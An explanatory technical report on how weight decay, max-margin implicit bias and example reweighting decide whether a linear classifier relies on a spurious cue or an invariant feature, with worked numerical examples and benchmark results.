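# How weight decay and maximum-margin training choose between a spurious cue and an invariant feature

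## Two features, one label: the choice and the terms needed to describe it

A classifier is a function that a computer fits to labelled examples so that it can sort new inputs into classes. Training data usually contain several properties that predict the label. Some, called invariant features (many papers write "core" or "stable" features), keep the same relation to the label after training. Others, called spurious cues or shortcuts, predict the label in training but not reliably afterwards. A classifier that relies on a spurious cue can do very well on data resembling its training set and then fail when circumstances change. Whether it uses the cue or the invariant feature depends partly on the data and partly on the training procedure, including weight decay, a routine step that shrinks a model's numerical weights during training.

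*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network fits these pictures well but fails on easy photographs of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to tell green landscapes from beige ones. The animal's shape was in every picture and would have been a better cue. The thought experiment had an empirical precedent in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, which used wildlife images from twenty fixed camera traps to measure how well recognition carries over to unfamiliar places. Because the cameras are fixed, the background hardly changes from one image to the next.

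Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. Statisticians usually mean something stricter, a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. Altering the tide would not brighten the night, since the phase of the moon explains both, yet the link is stable enough to be useful. A classifier that used it would keep working, so this report uses the definition based on stability. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) makes that definition precise. Take a family of data distributions that the classifier might meet, and find the classifier whose worst error over that family is smallest. The features it uses are invariant and the rest are spurious.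 The same feature, such as an image's background, can therefore be spurious for one family of distributions but not for another.

### Scores, margins and weight decay

Suppose each photograph reduces to two numbers, one for animal shape and one for background, positive when they suggest a cow and negative when they suggest a camel. The label is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products, usually with a constant that we can set to zero for now. The result is the score:

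score = (shape weight × shape) +

With weights of 2 and 1, a cow on grass with values (1, 1) scores 3. A positive score means "cow". The margin is the label times the score, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is right. A camel on grass, with values (−1, 1), scores −1 and has a margin of 1. If the weights are 1 and 2, the same camel scores +1 and has a margin of −1, so the classifier mislabels it as a cow.

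Data are linearly separable when some choice of weights and constant gives every training example a positive margin. For example, on a single feature, cows at 1 and 2 are separable from camels at −1 and −3. If one of the cows were at −2 instead, no threshold would separate the two classes.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, very often the logistic loss. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, write it as log(1 + exp(−margin)). The loss is 1.31 at a margin of −1, 0.69 at 0, 0.31 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, and it never reaches zero. On separable data, doubling the weights of a classifier that already classifies every example correctly doubles every margin and lowers the loss further.

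The Euclidean norm measures the size of the weights as the square root of the sum of their squares, so weights of 3 and 4 have norm 5. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. With a factor of 0.99, a weight of 2 becomes 1.98 before the loss gradient is applied. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty of λ times the squared norm to the loss. If the step size is η, the factor is 1 − 2ηλ, so η = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 give 0.99. Penalties used in practice are often much smaller. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives λ = 0.0001 as the default for ResNet50, a widely used image network.

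### Why the training loss leaves the choice open

Suppose the training set has two pictures, a cow on grass at (1, 1) and a camel on sand at (−1, −1). A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses shape alone, one with (0, 1) uses background alone, and one with (½, ½) uses both. All three give each picture a margin of 1, so they have the same training loss of 0.31 per picture. On a new picture of a cow on sand, at (1, −1), their margins are 1, −1 and 0, so the shape classifier is right, the background classifier is wrong, and the mixed classifier is undecided. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the three, but their squared norms are 1, 1 and ½. A penalty on the norm therefore selects the mixed classifier, even if nobody intended background to count as much as shape.

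The same situation arises in large models. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, point out that a model big enough to fit every training example has many solutions with zero training error. The inductive bias, meaning the preference built into the model class and the training algorithm, selects among them. Puli and colleagues describe that preference exactly for the linear case. Many hyperplanes separate the classes, and gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the direction of the max-margin classifier, the weights of smallest norm that give every example a margin of at least one.

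When the invariant feature predicts the label only imperfectly, the cue adds information, and the most accurate classifier for the training distribution uses both. Nagarajan and colleagues observe that many earlier theoretical accounts depended on this. It cannot fully explain why classifiers use cues, because in many tasks the invariant feature determines the label by itself. For example, a bird's body determines its kind, and the hair in a portrait determines the hair colour. In such tasks the best predictor for the training distribution ignores the cue, but Puli and colleagues find that ordinary training still produces models that depend on it.

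### Two meanings of "low variance"

A norm penalty affects features differently depending on their spread, and "low variance" can refer to either of two kinds. Within-class variance is a feature's spread around its mean among examples of one class. When it is small compared with the distance between the class means, the feature separates the classes cleanly. Total variance is the feature's spread over all examples. If two equally common classes have means +μ and −μ and the same within-class variance σ², the total variance is μ² + σ².

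A feature with small total variance must have class means close together, and a classifier then needs a large weight to pull the scores of the two classes apart. Under a norm penalty that is expensive. So a small within-class variance counts in a feature's favour and a small total variance counts against it. Six invented pictures show how far apart the two can be:

| Picture | Background | Shape |
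|---|---|---|
| Cow 1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Cow 2 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Cow 3 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Camel 1 | −3.9 | −0.1 |
| Camel 2 | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| Camel 3 | −4.1 | −0.9 |

The next table gives the variances calculated from these values. It adds a third feature, which is the same background measured in units a hundred times larger, so its values are a hundredth as large.

| | Background | Shape | Background ÷ 100 |
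|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class variance | 0.007 | 0.107 | 0.0000007 |
| Total variance | 16.007 | 0.357 | 0.0016 |
| Class mean ÷ within-class standard deviation | 49 | 1.5 | 49 |
| Weight needed for all margins ≥ 1, using this feature alone | 0.26 | 10 | 25.6 |

The background has lower within-class variance than shape and much higher total variance, so it separates the classes more cleanly and needs a smaller weight. Dividing the background by 100 leaves it exactly as clean but raises the weight it needs from 0.26 to 25.6, which is more than the noisier shape feature needs.

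Researchers have built both kinds of contrast into test problems. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses a numerical version of the cows and camels example, in which the animal features are multiplied by 0.01 and the background features by 1. An animal feature then needs a weight 100 times larger than a background feature to move the score equally far, which means 10,000 times the squared norm. The simulations by Sagawa and colleagues in 2020 keep the means of both kinds of feature at ±1 and vary the noise around them, with a variance of 100 for the invariant features and 1 for the cue. The invariant features have the larger total variance, 101 against 2, but this does not make them easier to use because almost all of it is noise. Small total variance therefore guarantees that using a feature takes a large weight norm, but large total variance does not guarantee that a small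 norm is enough.

### Three benchmark datasets

Much of the evidence from trained networks comes from a few datasets in which researchers know the cue and have labelled it.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the cue is the background (water or land). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. Label and cue define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the same researchers used hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the cue. The smallest of the four groups there is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

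CivilComments contains 450,000 online comments that crowdworkers marked as toxic or not. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a suite of benchmarks for data that change between training and use, also records whether a comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. Earlier classifiers tended to flag harmless comments as toxic because they mentioned such an identity. Eight identities and two labels give 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities, though some mention none.

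### Worst-group accuracy and the flipped test

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. With ordinary training and default regularisation, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. *WILDS* reports 92.2% and 56.0% on CivilComments. The average stays high despite these errors because the groups that contradict the cue are rare. The Waterbirds test set splits each class equally between the two backgrounds, but the reported average weights the groups by their training proportions.

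A flipped test reverses the relationship between the cue and the label in the test data, instead of dividing the data. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the extreme version, with all cows in deserts and all camels in meadows. Puli and colleagues use a milder one, in which the cue agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The accuracy of a classifier that used only the cue would fall from 90% to 10%, while that of one that used only a perfect invariant feature would stay at 100%. With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50%, so a score well below that is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the cue, because hard pictures or noisy labels alone would lower accuracy no further than chance.

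Worst-group accuracy is weaker evidence, because groups can differ in more than the cue. Labels may be noisier in one group than in another, and *WILDS* warns that annotators may disagree more about comments mentioning some identities. Toxic comments are also a minority in CivilComments, and models generally do worse on them. In *WILDS*, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments in training, without using identity information, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. A good part of the original gap therefore reflected the rarity of toxic comments. Some groups are also small, with only 520 toxic test comments that mention "other religions", and the original 56.0% had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over five training runs.

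*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 70.0% on CivilComments for group DRO, a method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The difficulty of the examples therefore cannot explain most of the shortfall on the two image datasets, though it may explain a fair amount of it on CivilComments.

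The worst group can also differ between models. For this reason, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) separately reports accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples, which is usually but not always the worst one. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue that a benchmark's behaviour depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the label, how easily the model learns the cue and how easily it learns the label. Only the first depends on the data alone. Worst-group scores are therefore hard to generalize from one dataset to another. In results that Bell and colleagues took from an earlier comparison, the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

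Both tests also miss partial reliance on the cue. With the earlier weights of 2 for shape and 1 for background, a cow on sand at (1, −1) still has a margin of 1, so the classifier gets every example in a flipped test right even though a third of its total weight is on the cue. A cow in a more extreme desert, at (1, −3), has a margin of −1 and is misclassified. Nagarajan and colleagues allowed the cue to take values at test time that it never took in training, so that they could study shifts like this too.

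More direct measures change the cue, or compare cases with and without it, and record how the predictions differ. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether a text classifier predicts the cue's label more often when the cue is present but contradicts the true label than when the cue is absent. *HullProbe* (2026) intervenes on parts of ship photographs. For deliberately planted shortcuts, its measure of reliance had a correlation of −0.94 with worst-group accuracy over 45 configurations, so worst-group accuracy can be a good indirect measure when the cue is known and strong. A weakness of interventions is that masking part of a photograph produces an image unlike anything in the training set.

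To find which feature a linear classifier depends on more, one can multiply each weight by the typical size of its feature and compare the products, which requires no test data. If the invariant feature takes the values ±1 and the cue ±B, the classifier depends more on the cue when B times the cue's weight exceeds the weight on the invariant feature. Puli and colleagues use this criterion in their proofs.

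## How a vanishing penalty leads to the max-margin classifier

In the last section, a norm penalty broke a tie between three classifiers with the same training loss. Exact ties are rare, but on linearly separable data we also know what a very small penalty does when the losses differ. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin classifier, as they do under gradient descent with no penalty. The direction of the weights is the proportions between them. Only these proportions affect the predicted class, since doubling every weight leaves the sign of every score unchanged.

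Much of the theory of spurious cues rests on these two results. For example, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) starts from them to analyse linear classifiers that take a trained network's internal representations as input.

### Two forms of one problem

The definition already given minimizes the norm of the weights while keeping every margin at least one. The max-margin problem can also be stated as fixing the norm at one and maximizing the smallest margin over the training examples. At norm one, the margin of a correctly classified example is its distance from the boundary between the classes, so the solution is the boundary that stays furthest from the nearest example.

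Rescaling the weights turns one form into the other. If weights of norm one have a smallest margin m, dividing them by m gives a smallest margin of one and a norm of 1/m. Conversely, if weights of norm N give every example a margin of at least one, dividing them by N gives weights of norm one whose smallest margin is at least 1/N. The largest possible m is therefore 1 divided by the smallest possible N, and both forms give the same direction.

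Suppose the training set has two pictures that show one feature each. A cow hidden in tall grass has shape 0 and background 1, and a camel in front of a blank wall has shape −0.1 and background 0. The cow's margin equals the background weight, and the camel's margin is a tenth of the shape weight. The smallest weights that bring both margins to one are 10 for shape and 1 for background, with a norm of 10.05. Dividing these weights by 10.05 scales them to norm one and gives each picture a margin of 1/10.05, or 0.0995. Equal weights of 0.707 also have norm one, but they give the camel a margin of only 0.071, and their norm would have to grow to 14.1 to bring that margin to one.

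A separable training set has only one max-margin classifier, because averaging two different solutions of equal norm would give a valid solution with a smaller norm. The examples whose margin is exactly one, called support vectors, determine it, so deleting any other example does not change the classifier.

### Why a tiny penalty favours the largest margin

In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie took the weights that minimise the total loss plus λ times the squared norm of the weights, and worked out what direction they approach as λ goes to zero.

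The first step of the proof is to show that the norm of the weights grows without limit as λ approaches zero. On separable data, large enough weights bring the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero, and the penalty on them is small when λ is tiny, so the minimum of loss plus penalty approaches zero. This can happen only if every margin keeps growing, which requires the norm to grow too.

At a large norm, the direction whose smallest margin is larger has the lower loss. For a large margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Take two directions whose smallest margins at norm one are m₁ and m₂, with m₁ > m₂, and scale both up to norm t. With n training examples, the first direction has a total loss of at most about n × e^(−t·m₁). The second has a loss of at least about e^(−t·m₂) from its worst example. The first loss is therefore lower once t exceeds ln(n)/(m₁ − m₂). The penalties are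 equal because the norms are equal. With 1,000 examples and smallest margins of 1 and 0.9, a norm of about 70 is enough.

For the cow and the camel, the direction with the lower loss depends on the norm of the weights. At norm 10, equal weights have a total logistic loss of 0.40 and the max-margin direction has 0.63, because equal weights fit the cow well enough to make up for their worse fit on the camel. At norm 100, equal weights have a loss of 0.00085 and the max-margin direction has 0.000095. The two losses are equal at a norm of about 25.

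The penalty has to be very small before the limit is a good description. In this example, the ratio of shape weight to background weight is 10 in the limit, but minimising the total logistic loss plus the penalty gives a ratio of 4.3 at λ = 10⁻⁴, 7.2 at 10⁻⁸ and 8.6 at 10⁻¹⁶. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) proves a theorem that explains why convergence is slow. The penalised solution is ln(1/λ) times the max-margin weights, with a deviation of order ln ln(1/λ), so the relative deviation shrinks very slowly as λ falls. When the penalty is well above zero, the minimiser is generally not the max-margin classifier, and a later section covers that case.

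### Gradient descent reaches the same direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, removed the penalty and followed the training algorithm instead. They proved that, on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss produces weights of the form

weights after t steps = max-margin weights × log t + remainder

For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, and for the exceptions it grows no faster than log log t. It therefore becomes negligible compared with the first term, so the direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whatever the starting weights. The proof needs a sufficiently small step size, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to any constant step size, including steps so large that the loss goes up and down during training.

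This again happens because the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the updates. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the norm keeps growing. At each step, every example adds a multiple of its own features (times its label) to the weights, and late in training that multiple is proportional to e^(−margin). If two examples have margins of 5 and 6, the first example's multiple is 2.7 times as large. Once the weights are ten times larger, the margins are 50 and 60 and the ratio is 22,000. Almost all further movement then comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and the weights turn into a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients. The solution of the smallest-norm problem has exactly this form, because any other component of the weights would add to the norm without increasing the support vectors' margins.

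The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If the weights are g times the max-margin weights, the support vectors have margin g, so g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g) and therefore increases like log t.

The agreement between the shrinking penalty and the unpenalised algorithm is an instance of a general result. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) compared gradient descent with the path that solutions follow as a limit on their norm is loosened. On separable data, for any convex loss that decreases strictly towards zero, if either path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one.

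### How slow the approach is

Soudry and colleagues show that the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t for almost all datasets, while the loss falls like 1/t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the training time. If training has run for a thousand steps, the first halving takes a million steps in total and the second takes a trillion.

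Replacing the logistic loss with the exponential loss e^(−margin), which behaves the same way at large margins, makes an exact calculation possible for the two pictures. If the weights start at zero and the steps are very small, the background weight at time t is ln(1 + t) and the shape weight is 10 × ln(1 + t/100), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time | Total loss | Shape weight ÷ background weight |
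|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 10⁸ | 0.000001 | 7.5 |
| 10¹² | 0.0000000001 | 8.3 |
| Limit | 0 | 10 |

At time 10,000 the loss is already small and both pictures are classified correctly, but the ratio is only halfway to its limit. With a step size of 0.1, reaching time 10¹² would take ten trillion steps.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Their theorem does not cover such a network, but the pattern was similar. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, and the validation error, measured on images outside the training set, fell slightly from 9.1% to 8.9%. Meanwhile, the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. As the norm grows, the loss also grows on every image the network still gets wrong, so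 a rising validation loss does not by itself mean that the classifier is getting worse.

This slow convergence is specific to gradient descent with a fixed step size. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) made the steps longer as the gradient shrank and improved the rate for the exponential loss from 1/log t to log t/√t. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) presents an even faster method. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a large fixed step also helps to lower the loss, but the loss can be low long before the classifier nears its final direction.

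### Switching weight decay off

Gradient descent is still biased toward small norm when weight decay is set to zero. Of all directions that separate the classes, it tends toward the one that needs the least norm to reach any given margin. The norm itself grows forever without a penalty. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it doubled from 13.6 at epoch 50 to 27.5 at epoch 4,000.

A linear model trained for long enough without weight decay should end up close to one trained with a tiny penalty. A spurious cue that lets the classifier reach its margins with smaller weights therefore keeps that advantage when weight decay is off. If the two models differ noticeably, the penalty was probably too large or training stopped too early.

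### Reweighting the examples

A common remedy for spurious cues is reweighting, for example multiplying the loss on the 56 Waterbirds images of waterbirds on land by a large factor. On separable data, fixed positive factors do not change the max-margin limit. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple argument for whole numbers. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies add no new requirement to the max-margin problem. The same result holds for other factors because the loss is exponential. Multiplying e^(−margin) by 100 is the same as lowering the margin by ln 100, or 4.6, and this fixed shift becomes negligible as margins grow without bound.

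The factors do affect the classifier before it reaches the limit. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that bounded positive factors leave both the limit and the 1/log t rate unchanged but alter the constant in front. Their bound on the distance is lower when the factors resemble the coefficients of the support vectors in the max-margin solution. In the two-picture example, these coefficients are 100 for the camel and 1 for the cow. If the camel gets a factor of 100, the ratio of the weights is exactly 10 from the start. With a factor of 10,000, the ratio overshoots to 20 at time 100, then falls to 15 at time 10,000 and 12.5 at time 10⁸ as it approaches 10.

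Trained networks behave in much the same way. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. The class weights strongly affected the share of images classified as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect on it after 1,000 epochs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 was a majority vote over nine runs. An L2 penalty, meaning a penalty on the squared norm, restored some of the effect, as one would expect if it stops the network's weights from growing large enough for the support vectors to dominate. Dropout, which switches off random units during training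 and does not penalise the norm, did not. One residual network, a type with shortcut connections between layers, kept an effect after 1,000 epochs, but only when it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

Unlike reweighting examples by positive factors, deleting them can remove support vectors. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the predictions shifted towards the other class, and the shift lasted.

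### Where the conditions fail

These results assume separable data, a loss with an exponential tail, a linear model and long training.

Separability is often a mild assumption. Rosset and colleagues note that data with very many features are almost always separable. When the data are not separable, the loss can have a finite minimum that depends on how the examples are weighted. Suppose the same picture appears twice, once labelled cow and once labelled camel. The score that minimizes the loss is 0 if both copies count equally, but ln 3, or about 1.1, if the cow copy counts three times as much. Longer training does not remove this difference. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, showed that a general training set splits into a separable part and a remainder. The weights settle at finite values in the directions that the remainder spans, and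 keep growing in the max-margin direction of the separable part. Xu and colleagues confirm that reweighting permanently changes the finite component.

The argument of Rosset and colleagues requires a loss that becomes vastly larger when a large margin shrinks slightly. With the loss 1/margin, a 10% smaller margin increases the loss by only 11% at any scale, so the worst example never dominates the total loss. Wang and colleagues proved that for such losses the limit depends on the factors given to the examples. For the cow and the camel, their formula gives a limiting ratio of 2.2 without reweighting, 10 with a factor of 100 on the camel, and 46 with a factor of 10,000. The resulting margin can also be poor. Ji, Dudík and colleagues constructed datasets on which the margin reached with the loss 1/margin shrinks like 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, while the best possible margin stays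 constant.

With the hinge loss, training with a vanishing penalty and training with no penalty lead to different outcomes. This loss falls linearly until the margin reaches one and is exactly zero beyond that. Rosset and colleagues show that a vanishing penalty leads to the max-margin classifier. According to Nacson and colleagues, gradient descent without a penalty typically stops at a finite solution that depends on the starting weights.

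In linear models, the main complication is the constant term. Soudry and colleagues point out that if the constant is treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals one, its square counts towards the norm, whereas the standard support vector machine leaves the constant out of the norm. The two versions can therefore give different boundaries. Using a neural network, or an optimiser such as Adam, can lead to other solutions.

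Ordinary training runs are often too short for the limit to apply. Practitioners typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton found that it needed more than 100 before its predictions under the more extreme class weights stabilised. If training stops early, the model's own weights are still moderate, so examples far from the boundary and the factors attached to them still affect the classifier, much as they do under a moderate penalty.

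## Both features separate the classes: why the tighter one gets more weight

A classifier of small norm rarely puts all its weight on one useful feature. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show why with a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. The training set is a single example with two core features, worth 1 and 0, a spurious feature worth 1, and a target of 2. If the model uses only the core features, the smallest weights that fit the example are 2 and 0, with a squared norm of 4. If it can also use the spurious feature, it can put a weight of 1 on the first core feature and 1 on the spurious one. The prediction is still 2, but the squared norm is only 2, because one large weight adds more to a sum of squares than two weights half its size.

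If the spurious feature had a value of 3 in this example, the smallest weights that give a prediction of 2 would be 0.2 on the core feature and 0.6 on the spurious one. The spurious feature would then contribute 1.8 of the 2. The weights would be in the same 1 to 3 ratio as the feature values.

Sharing weight in this way is not always harmful. In Khani and Liang's problem, the true target is twice the sum of the two core features, and the spurious feature equals the first core feature plus α times the second. The training example gives no information about the second core feature, so a model without the spurious feature gives it no weight. A model with the spurious feature gives it an implicit weight of α, which is closer to the true value of 2 when α is between 0 and 4. Removing one cue can also shift weight to another. With two spurious features worth 1 each, the smallest-norm weights are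 ⅔ on each of the three active features, and deleting one cue raises the weight on the other to 1. Khani and Liang saw a similar effect when they removed hair colour as a cue from a network that predicted from CelebA portraits whether a person wore lipstick. The network became less robust to changes in whether the person wore earrings.

### A two-feature example

In classification, each margin must be at least one rather than match a target exactly, and the hardest examples determine the weights. Suppose the label times the invariant feature is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.8, and the label times the cue evenly between 0.9 and 1.1. Both products average 1 and are always positive, so either feature alone classifies every training example correctly. The two features vary independently within each class, and the training set includes the worst combination, (0.2, 0.9).

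With positive weights, that example has the smallest margin, because no other example has a lower value on either feature. The max-margin problem therefore reduces to finding the smallest weights for which

0.2 × invariant weight + 0.9 × cue weight = 1

Using the cue alone requires a weight of 1.111, for a squared norm of 1.235. Giving the invariant feature a weight of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared norm, but it lets the cue's weight fall to 1.089, which saves 0.049. Each further increase helps less, and the squared norm is smallest when the weights are 0.235 for the invariant feature and 1.059 for the cue. These weights are 0.2 and 0.9, each divided by 0.2² + 0.9² = 0.85, so the ratio is 4.5 to 1 in favour of the cue.

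| Features used | Invariant weight | Cue weight | Squared norm | Accuracy on a flipped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | 5 | 0 | 25 | 100% |
| Cue alone | 0 | 1.111 | 1.235 | 0% |
| Both (max-margin) | 0.235 | 1.059 | 1.176 | 0% |

In the flipped test, the label times the cue lies between −1.1 and −0.9. The max-margin classifier gets every example wrong, since even the most favourable one, at (1.8, −0.9), has a margin of 0.42 − 0.95 = −0.53. A classifier using only the invariant feature would get every example right, but it needs about 21 times the squared norm.

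The cue gets more weight here because the lowest value of the label times the cue is high. The cue's within-class standard deviation is an eighth of the invariant feature's (0.058 against 0.46), but the max-margin classifier does not depend on standard deviations. If the label times the cue ranged from 0.9 to 5, the cue would have the larger within-class variance and the weights would be the same, because only the spread towards the other class affects them. For two features with the same mean, the tighter one usually has the higher minimum, so low within-class variance is normally an advantage.

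The spread itself can matter earlier in training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) analyses a two-layer neural network using each feature's noise-to-signal ratio. At a certain point early in training, the core feature's contribution to the output is at most roughly proportional to the cue's ratio divided by the core feature's ratio. A cue with a much lower ratio therefore determines the output almost alone, even if the core feature predicts the class more reliably.

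### The single-feature-margin rule

The single-feature margin is the smallest value, over the training examples, of the label times one feature. It is 0.2 for the invariant feature and 0.9 for the cue. The example follows a general rule:

weight on a feature = its single-feature margin ÷ sum of all the squared single-feature margins

The hardest example can be written as a vector whose coordinates are its single-feature margins. Its overall margin is the length of this vector times the component of the weights along it. Any perpendicular component adds to the norm of the weights without raising this margin, so the smallest-norm weights that achieve a given margin point along the vector. These weights are all positive, so every other example has a margin at least as large. The sum of support vectors that Soudry and colleagues describe therefore has only one term here.

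The rule requires every single-feature margin to be positive, so the cue can have no exceptions (training examples where it points to the wrong class). The next section removes that restriction. The rule also leaves out the constant term, which is best set to zero when the classes mirror each other, as they do here. If they don't mirror each other and the constant is not penalized, half the gap between the two classes on each feature replaces the single-feature margin.

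The 4.5 to 1 ratio in the two-feature example also requires the worst combination to occur in the data. When the features vary independently within a class, a large sample will contain something close to it, but a small random sample often will not, and the cue's advantage is then somewhat smaller. If the two features are linked, the ratio can move in either direction. Suppose the hardest shapes always come with the clearest backgrounds, so that the label times the cue falls steadily from 1.1 to 0.9 as the label times the invariant feature rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The hardest example is then (0.2, 1.1), and the ratio rises to 5.5 to 1.

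Nagarajan and colleagues construct a more surprising case, in which the invariant feature and the cue add up to 1 in every example of one class and to −1 in every example of the other. If the label times the invariant feature again runs from 0.2 to 1.8, the label times the cue runs from 0.8 down to −0.8 and averages zero. The cue is useless on its own, but max-margin training gives both features a weight of 1, because the cue cancels the variation in the invariant feature and every example gets a margin of exactly 1. The squared norm is 2, compared with 25 for the invariant feature alone. Reversing the sign of the cue at test time would make the classifier wrong on 19% of the examples.

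Many unreliable cues can together act as one reliable cue. Nagarajan and colleagues consider an invariant feature that always equals the label and many independent cues that each equal the label somewhat more than half the time. With enough cues, their sum has the right sign on every training example. The rule then applies to the invariant feature, whose margin is 1, and to the best norm-one combination of cues, whose margin grows with the square root of the number of cues. For 1,000 training examples and 2,500 cues that are each right 60% of the time, the norm of the cue weights is almost certainly at least five times the weight on the invariant feature.

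### Changing the scale of the cue

Multiplying the cue by a factor B also multiplies its single-feature margin by B. In the two-feature example, the ratio of cue weight to invariant weight becomes 4.5 × B. Because the cue's values are also B times as large, the ratio of the two features' typical contributions to the score becomes 4.5 × B².

| Cue multiplied by | Cue weight ÷ invariant weight | Cue contribution ÷ invariant contribution | Accuracy on a flipped test |
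|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.41 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 0% |

At a factor of 0.3, the cue has the larger weight but contributes less than half as much as the invariant feature, and the model classifies most flipped examples correctly.

Like the earlier change of units for the background feature, these factors leave the information in the cue unchanged, but a factor of 2 doubles the cue's advantage in weight and quadruples its advantage in contribution. Montazery and Wilson note in *Rescale-Invariant SVM for Binary Classification* that rescaling the features can change the results of support vector machines, which are max-margin classifiers. Puli and colleagues include such a factor, B, in the setting of their main theorem because a large B lets a classifier use the cue while adding little to the norm of its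 weights.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* includes a test problem in which the spurious cue has the advantage of larger scale. The class means of the invariant features are at ±0.1, while those of the spurious features are drawn from a standard normal distribution and are typically several times further from zero, with the same noise around the means for both. A classifier can usually separate the classes using the spurious features alone, but the means of those features differ between the environments the data come from.

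Holstege and colleagues attribute the scale effect to the fact that minimizing the norm favors features with large total variance. In the two-feature example, the cue has the advantage because it varies so little within each class. Total variance cannot explain this advantage, since the cue's is smaller than the invariant feature's (1.00 against 1.21).

Dividing each feature by its overall standard deviation, the usual remedy for arbitrary units, therefore does not help here. It shrinks the invariant feature by about 10% and leaves the cue almost unchanged. The ratio of the cue's weight to the invariant feature's rises from 4.5 to 4.9, and the cue's contribution rises from 4.5 to 5.4 times that of the invariant feature.

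### More examples, smaller margins

In the two-feature example, no value of the invariant feature comes closer to the other class than 0.2, however large the sample. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so a larger sample tends to contain a more extreme example, which shrinks the single-feature margin.

Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives a simple bound. The expected maximum of n Gaussian draws with mean zero is at most their standard deviation times √(2 ln n), and by symmetry the same holds for how far the lowest draw falls below the mean. This gives a common rough estimate:

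single-feature margin ≈ mean − standard deviation × √(2 ln n)

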